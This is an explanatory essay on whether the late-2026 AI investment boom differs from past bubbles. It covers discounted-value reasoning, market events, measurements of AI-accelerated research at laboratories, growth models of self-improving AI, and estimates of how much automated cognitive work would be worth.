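# Does transformative or self-improving AI make comparisons with past bubbles inapplicable?

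## Bubbles, past manias and the argument that AI is an exception

A bubble is a period in which an asset's price is well above its fundamental value, which is what its expected future payments are worth today. Economists and historians use the word for many episodes, including Dutch tulip bulbs in the 1630s, British railway shares in the 1840s and internet companies at the end of the 1990s. Since about 2023, investors have invested heavily in artificial intelligence (AI), including the laboratories that train the models, chip makers and data center owners. Many people expect this boom to end as those episodes did.

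One argument is that AI does not belong with past bubbles. Railways carried goods and the internet carried messages, but AI may come to do the research that produces better AI, and after that most of the mental work people now do. Even a modest chance of such a future could be worth enough today to justify high prices. Whether this argument works depends in part on what makes a price too high.

### What makes a price too high

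A share is a claim to future payments. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime and because next year's dollar may never arrive. Investors therefore divide each expected payment by a factor that grows with the wait:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here V is the fundamental value, C₁ is the payment investors expect after one year, C₂ the payment after two, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return they require for waiting and bearing risk. Take a company that will pay $6 a share next year, $6 the year after, and $100 in the third year, when it closes. With r at 8 percent, those payments are worth $5.56, $5.14 and $79.38 today, so V is about $90. A price of $150 would be a bubble, but $95 would not, since nobody knows the payments or the right discount rate that exactly.

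Most companies have no set closing date, so small disagreements about growth or the discount rate lead to large disagreements about value. If a company's payments to shareholders grow forever at a steady rate g, their present value is C₁/(r − g), where C₁ is next year's payment and r is the discount rate. A share that will pay $4 next year is worth $100 when r is 8 percent and g is 4 percent, but $200 if g is 6 percent. Sensible people can easily differ by two percentage points over the long-run growth of an AI company's profits, which in this example doubles the valuation. The discount rate matters just as much. With g at 4 percent, raising r from 8 to 9 percent cuts the share's value from $100 to $80, even if expectations about the technology haven't changed.

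The payments in the formula are averages over all possible outcomes, so hindsight can mislead. Suppose the promised $100 in the three-year example is replaced by a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing. The expected payment is still $100, so investors who ask for the same 8 percent will still pay $90. Nine times in ten they will lose most of it, and the price chart will look like that of a burst bubble, although nobody overpaid. Conversely, someone who pays $300 for the same share and collects $1,000 overpaid but was lucky.

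A single crash does not show that the price before it was unjustified, but a long run of crashes is better evidence. If investors gave each of twenty separate ventures a one-in-ten chance of success, and those estimates were right, all twenty would fail only about 12 percent of the time. The relevance of past crashes to AI therefore depends largely on whether AI is the same kind of investment as the railways and the dot-coms.

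People also use "bubble" without referring to prices. Miessler (2025), in *No, AI Is Not a Bubble*, describes a typical argument in which one side means hype that comes to nothing and the other means only overinflation, as with the dot-coms, after which the internet carried on. Technology investors also distinguish a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" speculative one. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, thought it likely that both were under way.

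Overpriced shares, overbuilding and fragile financing are different problems, and each can occur without the others. Overbuilding means building more physical capacity than customers will pay for during its useful life. Financing is fragile when a borrower's debts fall due before the income arrives, or when a supplier's sales depend on money it put into its customers. A railway may run half empty for decades even though its first shareholders paid a fair price given the chance that its trains would be full. A busy data center can still bankrupt an owner who borrowed too much for too short a time. Evidence that AI shares are fairly priced therefore doesn't rule out overbuilding or fragile financing.

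### The market at the end of 2026

On November 19, 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became the first of the big AI laboratories to list on the stock market. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Including the extra shares that the underwriters took up, it sold 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026), the largest flotation on record. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The next day a rout in AI shares took the S&P 500 index down 3.7 percent and left it more than 10 percent below its October 6 record, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic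 closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 the following week and then closed at $106.45 on November 30. The company's market value had varied by almost $700 billion in less than two weeks, and it is hard to believe that anyone had a very firm estimate of its fundamental value.

The slide was broad but, so far, much smaller than the collapse after 2000. The Nasdaq-100, an index heavy with technology companies, ended November between 13 and 14 percent below its October peak but still about 7 percent up for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed November's losses to fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' win in the midterm elections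 and to the prospect of tight monetary policy. Tight monetary policy lowers share prices through the discount rate, so losses from that source don't show that investors doubt AI. The news of December 4 bore more directly on AI's prospects. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent short of its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost 8 percent that day. Nvidia also had its own problems, as senators had just questioned its chief executive about advanced chips that ended up in China, but Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) traced the wider worry to whether AI can earn enough to justify what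 companies have spent on it.

Gary Gensler, who headed the US Securities and Exchange Commission under President Biden, told CNN in November that AI is "already a bubble". Wilkins (2026), in *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*, quotes him comparing it with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. In his account, capital markets pay for the infrastructure, "the revenues come later", and at some point construction levels off and shrinks. Gensler expects a recession to begin before the 2028 election. In a longer account from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫* (2026), he argues that spending on data centers and chips has outrun profit growth, while circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals hide how much lenders stand to lose. He thinks the largest technology companies may well survive, but that the cloud firms that rent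 computing power to AI developers may not.

Nearly all of this concerns overbuilding and fragile financing. It could all be true and Anthropic's shares could still be worth what people paid for them. The same goes for a warning from Scott Galloway of New York University, whom 财联社 also cites, that the demand behind trillions of dollars of AI infrastructure increasingly comes from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ed Yardeni, an optimistic market strategist, does address prices, calling the market a self-correcting bubble in which worry about high valuations keeps them from rising too far. He points out that chipmakers' shares now trade at a lower multiple of profits than the market as a whole.

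Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the bank's staff were modeling three possible outcomes of AI, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). These were a productivity boom, a rise in unemployment, and a payoff disappointing enough to drag share prices down. Only the third resembles the usual course of a mania, because AI has large effects in the other two.

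### The argument that AI is an exception

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist who invested through the dot-com years, briefly made the case for an exception in *AI Bubble or Not?*, a post on his blog Continuations written before Anthropic went public. He sees similarities to the 1990s in "fantastically extended" valuations and in the circular flow of money, with Nvidia at the center as the internet provider AOL was then. AOL had invested in companies that spent most of the money on advertising with AOL, and when investors stopped funding such companies, AOL's business collapsed.

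But Wenger also sees two differences from the dot-com bubble. First, dot-com companies had too little bandwidth and too few people willing to pay online, whereas people and AI agents now use as many tokens (the small pieces of text in which laboratories measure and sell a model's work) as the laboratories can supply. Second, he calls AI "the first ever technology with the potential for recursive self-improvement". He thinks it is already in the early stages of that process, which could speed up sharply at any moment.

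Others have made parts of the same case. The New Yorker's *Is A.I. Actually a Bubble?* (2025) opens with the idea that the familiar story of boom and bust fits badly with what the technology might do. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which presented itself to investors in 2026 as both an AI company and a rocket company, went much further. It predicted that its AI sales might one day reach $26.5 trillion, more than China's yearly output (Landymore, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, 2026).

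Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the whole economy's growth or living standards at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Since AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its economic effects, AGI could exist for some years without being transformative, for instance if companies were slow to adopt it. Self-improving AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors; in the full, "recursive" form, it does this research without human researchers. Cognitive labor is paid work that people do mainly by thinking, writing, calculating or deciding.

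With these terms the argument has five premises:

1. AI may come to automate its own development.
2. AI may come to automate most cognitive labor.
3. No past technology could do either, so past manias are no guide to how this boom will end.
4. AI shares are therefore options on that outcome, in the sense that a buyer can gain enormously and can lose no more than the price, and the chance of the outcome is large enough to justify what the shares cost.
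5. Today's owners would receive the gains.

A defender of this argument can accept that most AI companies may fail, that some data centers may stand empty, and that the most likely result for any one investor may be a heavy loss. The share with a 90% chance of paying nothing was still worth $90. The defender only needs a good outcome that is large enough, and comes soon enough, to outweigh the bad ones.

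The projected market is so large because of premise 2. Railways could earn only what people would pay to move themselves and their goods, and web shops only what people would spend on shopping. AGI would compete for wages, which are a far larger pool. Landymore treats the SpaceX figure as fantasy, and it probably is as a forecast for one company, but it shows what kind of market the optimists have in mind. OpenAI's present revenue is about one five-hundredth of $26.5 trillion. No plausible growth in what companies spend on software would close that gap, but taking over a large part of the world's payroll might.

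Under premise 1, AI speeds up its own development, so the large payments arrive sooner. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $21 today, and $100 due in five years is worth $68. Moving the payments from twenty years away to five would therefore more than triple the fundamental value of the shares, even if the payments themselves were no larger.

Premise 3 is most plausible in a limited form. Its defender can accept that history is useful and claim only that the failure rate of past manias is a poor guide to AI's chances. Earlier technologies such as the locomotive could not design better versions of themselves, and no earlier boom offered a product that might replace most of the educated workforce. If the defender is right, even twenty failures in twenty past ventures would be weak evidence about the twenty-first.

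A defender of the AI exception who dismisses a crash because most good gambles fail cannot then cite a rising market as support. Any share price can also look fair if the imagined payoff is large enough. Buyers in 1999 believed that the internet would change everything, and they were largely right about the internet itself. The premises therefore need evidence from outside the stock market. It is also possible to accept some of them and reject others. Someone may agree that AI will automate both its own development and most cognitive labor, but still think the chance of a large payoff is too small to justify present prices, or expect the gains to go to customers, late entrants or the state.

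Wenger is close to that position. He has no doubt that AI will transform the world, but he gives only about a 25 percent chance that recursive self-improvement, together with much cheaper inference (the running of a finished model), will "make the economics work in time", and about a 75 percent chance of a major correction. He worries about the laboratories' costs because he thinks investors heavily subsidize each token sold, while competition from open models and rich technology companies keeps the laboratories from charging more. In answer to the kind of point that Yardeni makes, he argues that Nvidia's shares look reasonable next to its profits, but that those profits will last only as long as its customers can keep finding money for chips.

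Wenger's odds of one in four are not enough to tell whether the shares are overpriced, because he does not give the payoff. Leaving discounting aside, a share that returns five times its price in the good case and nothing otherwise is a bargain at those odds, but one that returns only double is a bad buy. His numbers are therefore compatible with either a bubble or a fair price for a long shot.

The rescue he imagines requires the cost of inference to fall steeply. But he also expects that if this happens while open models keep up, the laboratories will face pressure to cut prices, and value will shift from the models to the businesses built around them. AI could then improve itself and cover its costs, and the laboratories' shareholders could still lose their money.

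## AI that speeds up its own development

The first premise, that AI may come to automate its own development, can mean different things depending on the model's role in research. As a tool, a model writes code or analyzes data for a researcher who decides what to try and checks the result. A model that leads a project plans, runs and interprets the experiments, while a person sets the goal, supervises and can overrule it. A model that replaces researchers also chooses the questions, and would produce a better successor without human help. Only this last case is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. In the other two, AI can still speed up progress, but the supply of human researchers continues to limit the pace.

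### Older loops

Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Some of the first steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which helped miners dig up the engines' fuel. In the 1770s John Wilkinson's boring machine cut cylinders round enough for James Watt's engine, and steam engines later drove the machine tools that made parts for better machine tools. Engineers now use software running on the previous generation of chips to lay out new chips, which have billions of transistors, too many to place by hand.

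In each of these loops, the machines supplied power, precision or calculation, and people supplied the ideas. Watt had to think of the separate condenser himself, and building more engines did not increase the number of people who could have such ideas. Chip design is closest to the AI case because the software does part of the designers' work. Yet chip companies have needed more and more engineers to keep improving their products at the same pace.

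A technology that also supplied the ideas for its own improvement would be new, and the number of researchers would grow with the technology. Laboratories could copy an artificial researcher onto any free chip in minutes, whereas a better steam engine took months to build and years to spread. Albert Wenger, on Continuations, calls AI the first technology with this potential. He is right if this means supplying the ideas, but many earlier technologies also helped people to improve them.

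### When a loop accelerates

Even a complete loop need not speed up. Economists often describe research with an equation of this kind:

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

A is the capability of AI, and E is the research effort that goes into improving it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort raises the pace of improvement. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41 percent, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this effect stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

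As long as people supply the effort, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire, but if AI supplies it, E rises with A. In the simplest case, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.7. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes about 19 percent less time. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes less than two months, and all ten, a thousandfold improvement, take about four years and eight months. With β at 1.25 instead, each doubling takes about 19 percent more time than the last. The tenth then takes almost five years, and all ten take nearly 25. AI does all of the research in both cases, so someone could be right that AI will replace its researchers and wrong to expect an explosion. (Taken literally, the formula with β = 0.7 has A becoming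 infinite after a little over five years. Something it leaves out would stop that, so it is a guide to a limited number of doublings.)

Research needs physical inputs as well as thought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technological progress in general, splits E into cognitive labor C and physical inputs P, combined as C^γ · P^(1−γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight on cognitive labor. If C rises with A while P stays fixed, progress accelerates only if γλ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, progress accelerates if γ is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6.

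Nobody knows these parameters well. Researchers usually estimate only the ratio λ/β, which they call r, and the threshold is then r = 1. In the two worked cases, r is 1.43 and 0.8. When the pace of progress is steady, effort is growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. (Algorithmic efficiency rises as a given result requires less computing.) Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this as a common way to estimate r.

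Its weakness is that laboratories were buying far more chips over the same years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates from this period may credit software with gains that depended on the extra computing. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. Existing estimates also use training efficiency, which may respond differently to research than the efficiency of running a finished model.

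Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. With only the 2025 amount of computing, they might be just 2.5 times as efficient, which is the relevant figure for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips. He guesses that companies measure progress in a way that keeps this bias small. But if research inputs tripled over that year, r would be 1.10 by the first figure and 0.83 by the second. If the true value is anywhere near 1, a fairly small correction is therefore enough to change the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

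### What the measurements of 2026 found

Even if the parameters are uncertain, one can ask how much research AI now does and whether progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each model, it then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

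Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. METR's first study, in March 2025, had found a doubling time of about seven months. The more recent trend was already close to four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the new estimate is only slightly faster. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

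METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations, a large part of METR's own work, and its researchers found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Laboratories train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. A choice of research direction is hard to check this way because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

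Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's horizons are misleading even for ordinary research work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's trend to September 1 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, while Naam's ratios put OpenAI's internal figure at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9. The gap shrinks when he compares model with model, but it is still more than thirtyfold. Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. Part of the gap may also come from requests that no one could have fulfilled, an objection Naam addresses, but it would take a great many such requests to explain a gap that large.

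Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct figure for AI's share of research. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the 26 percent figure is uncertain. The increase is harder to dismiss, because any bias toward high ratings would presumably have affected the February figure too.

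The share of the work that AI does differs from the speed-up it provides. If people would otherwise have done that 26 percent themselves, in sequence with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its part instantly, because the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before. The same reasoning applies to AI as a tool. A discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa gives the example of a laboratory where half of the work is not coding and nothing can substitute for it. However easy it becomes to produce code, useful output there can at most double. Researchers may well produce far more than twice as much code, but they will use much of it to test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

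Direct trials have also become harder to run. METR found that the AI of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. By its February progress report, METR (2026) had data suggesting that later models speed developers up, but it no longer considered the trial method reliable. Surveys are a weak substitute. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey on automated research gave little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

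In the autumn, METR investigated the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic. On AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the broader conclusion as a pace roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase, although it has no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because the public models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

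This is the strongest evidence for premise 1 so far, but also the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on whether AI caused the speed-up, which is the question that matters most.

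### Research taste

Coding is only part of research, and a laboratory with unlimited programmers could still waste its chips on bad experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose experiments well, using eight new tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments for every model. For comparison, 24 experts worked with the same agent and the same budget as the models, 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best expert attempt on each task served as the baseline.

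The score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 a run, compared with $9,100 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then.

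That looks like a sharp acceleration, but it appears in only one of the study's two measures. The other ignores chip time and compares only the quality of the final result. On that measure, scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. Newer models do reach a good result much sooner than older ones did, which is still very valuable to a laboratory short of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model sort 540 of the submissions by novelty, and none contained a structural component that was absent from the literature. Neither did roughly 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either, so the result doesn't establish that models can only recombine what people invent. It shows that skillful recombination works well in a task limited to 40 hours on one chip, but it is little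 evidence about whether people or models will have the next big idea.

Two other findings affect how far the result applies to real laboratories. Four of the tasks had a hidden scoring rule, as real problems usually do. On these, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. In the transcripts examined, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The study also did not require the humans or the models to choose which problem was worth solving.

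Jaffe and Sherburn used the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, to work out what their TasteVal trend would mean for the growth condition. Without the trend, the model gives a 51 percent chance that improving research taste could by itself sustain a runaway loop. With it, the chance rises to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research, which uses thousands of chips at once, as it does in research on a single chip.

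### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly they predict. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 to a choice among 2.1.

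In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

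AI-led research is one possible cause of such a break, and a backlog of human research is another. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The figures fit this account quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI had a lot of catching up to do. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve should flatten once the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz also mentions that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the early scores, and that the test set, taken from OpenAI's own code, is small.

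Broader measures of capability have not shown the same break in trend. METR's hypothesis, suggested in a note of December 5, is that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which the loss does not capture (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The loss also leaves out everything that models learn afterward through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stressed when he published Anthropic's own curve (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from that later stage. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that the pace of AI has changed sevenfold.

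### Chips, experiments and data as limits

The main objection to the loop is that the scarce input is computing power for experiments, rather than thinking. AI researchers learn by running experiments, so a million artificial researchers with the same chips as before would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on how easily research effort can substitute for computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the first attempt to measure this, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is high when a company can easily replace one input with the other and zero when it needs both in fixed proportion. In the paper's basic model, computing and labor are strong substitutes, so a self-improvement loop could run on existing chips. In a second model, which accounts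 for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, and extra researchers are useless without extra chips. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires experiments at full scale.

The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around the shortage, including better extrapolation from small trials, software that lets each trial use less computing power, and ideas that need no trial. TasteVal supports part of this reply. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 reaches the same result with less than half the chip time, as they could with a faster chip. But its tasks were deliberately small, and under the second model, small experiments may not settle questions about large systems. Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment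 of Anthropic found no bottleneck so far that would stop a further speed-up, but Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, including the analysis behind that finding.

The stock of chips is not fixed either, because laboratories have kept adding to it. A self-improvement loop that needs more computing power can continue for as long as someone finances larger training runs. But its pace then depends on how quickly new capacity can be built and how long investors will wait for returns, which makes AI look more like the older technologies.

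People can be the scarce input too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better AI gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the set of human-only tasks. While any of those tasks remain, getting more out of each chip helps less and less, because they limit overall progress. On this view, the thing to watch is how quickly AI takes over the last human-only tasks. These are likely to be the ones that need judgment, where METR found models weakest.

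Data may also limit how much AI can speed up its own development. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of yearly model recipes and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If AI can improve the recipes but not the data, it can add only to the smaller of these gains. But the collections improved partly because people found better ways to filter and extract text, and AI can do that work. The experiment also used far less computing power than a commercial training run, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

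### Faster progress with people still in the loop

The evidence for some acceleration is now fairly good. Anthropic's measured pace has about doubled, models choose experiments more efficiently than experts on small tasks, and Claude leads some research, up from almost none at the start of the year. But this doesn't settle whether λ is greater than β, because a year of faster progress could be the start of either an explosion or a temporary boost. Suppose AI assistance doubled the effective research effort over the past year. With λ = 1, the pace of progress would double even if β were 1.25. If effort then stopped growing, the next doubling of capability would cut the pace by 58 percent, erasing the gain.

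Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that approach. A fourth measure, in which models had five attempts to write code without tools, showed no acceleration.

It would be stronger evidence if each doubling took less time than the last while the number of chips and researchers stayed the same. No laboratory has published such a test, and none is likely to stop buying chips to run one. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) offer more practical conditions for thinking that self-improvement without people is near. For instance, models would be moving from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and engineers would be handing over more of their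 work with no loss of quality. There has been clear progress on these conditions, but they mostly concern engineering, and AI could meet them while people still decided what to build.

People may also stay in the loop because they insist on it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on the loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If laboratories kept to such limits, the final step of removing people from the loop would depend on progress in safety as well as in AI.

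Shareholders can gain from AI that speeds up its own development even if laboratories still need all their human researchers, because any lasting speed-up brings the payoff closer and so makes it worth more today. For the payoff to arrive in a year or two, though, each doubling of AI capability would probably have to take less time than the last.

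## AI that does most cognitive work, and how much that would be worth

Machines have long automated tasks. A spreadsheet adds up a column of figures, which frees the accountant for other work. Sometimes machines take over a whole job, as they did with elevator operators and most typists. Those workers could look for other jobs, because a machine that runs an elevator can't answer letters. Premise 2, that AI may come to automate most cognitive labor, goes much further. If it did, an accountant who lost her job and retrained as a lawyer or programmer would find the same AI already doing that work.

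Workers can keep most of an economy's income even after machines take over most of its tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic. Over the same period, the share of income going to owners of capital rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Workers kept the larger share because the remaining tasks still needed them and, unlike machines, they could not be manufactured.

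Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses two formulas to describe how AGI would change the economy. In the industrial age, output is A · F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labor. Companies can build more K but not more L, so labor became the scarce input and wages rose. With AGI, output becomes A · F(K, L + M), where M is machines that can fully replace workers. Companies can build M, so labor stops being scarce. Electricity, computers and other general-purpose technologies (inventions that spread through the whole economy) raised A and K, but none added an M that could do most of what educated people do.

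### Sizing the prize

World output is nearly $111 trillion a year, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, puts US workers' share of income at 60 percent and the share of US employees in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) at 62.4 percent. If both ratios held worldwide, total wages would be about $67 trillion and cognitive wages about $42 trillion. Actual cognitive wages are probably lower because poorer countries have fewer office workers, although cognitive workers also tend to earn more than average.

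AI won't do all of this work soon. Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for 2030 but don't give probabilities for them. In the extreme one, AI can affect half of all labor tasks and people use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time, so it takes part in 30 percent of all labor. It works alone in 90 percent of those cases and helps a paid worker in the rest. AI must also cost less than the worker did, or companies would have little reason to switch. The table applies these assumptions to world wages and adds a fourth case, in which AI does all cognitive work for a tenth of what that work costs now.

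| | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | All cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labor in which AI takes part | 4% | 12% | 30% | 62.4% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Present wages for the work AI does alone | $1.3 trillion | $6.0 trillion | $18 trillion | $42 trillion |
| Cost of AI relative to the worker | 74% | 64% | 45% | 10% |
| Yearly AI sales at today's volume of work | $1.0 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $8.1 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
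| Yearly AI sales with extra demand | $1.1 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $12 trillion | $13 trillion |

The last row assumes, in line with Korinek and colleagues' model, that customers buy about half a percent more cognitive work when its price falls by 1 percent. It leaves out growth in the rest of the economy, AI sold to help human workers, and anything AI might do that nobody pays for today. However, it applies US adoption rates to the whole world, which is generous.

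On these assumptions, the whole AI industry's sales would be between about $1 trillion and $13 trillion a year. Even the low end is about twenty times OpenAI's current revenue, but the industry would have to pay for chips, power and staff out of those sales. The total also depends heavily on the price, and could fall even as AI does more of the world's work. If AI did all cognitive work at half the present cost, sales would be about $29 trillion, allowing for extra demand. At a hundredth of the present cost, they would be about $4 trillion, although customers would be getting ten times as much work done as today.

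SpaceX's $26.5 trillion is more than twice the total for the extreme scenario. Axios explains that the figure is an addressable market, the most SpaceX could take in if it won every potential customer, though Landymore treats it as a prediction of sales. AI used by businesses accounts for $22.7 trillion of it, according to Oman Observer's *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*. The estimate leaves out China and Russia, which produce roughly a fifth of the world's output. Without them, the $42 trillion of cognitive wages falls to about $33 trillion. To collect $22.7 trillion from the rest of the world's businesses, AI companies would have to do nearly all of today's cognitive work and charge more than two thirds of the wage for it. A monopolist might be able to collect that much, but competing laboratories could not.

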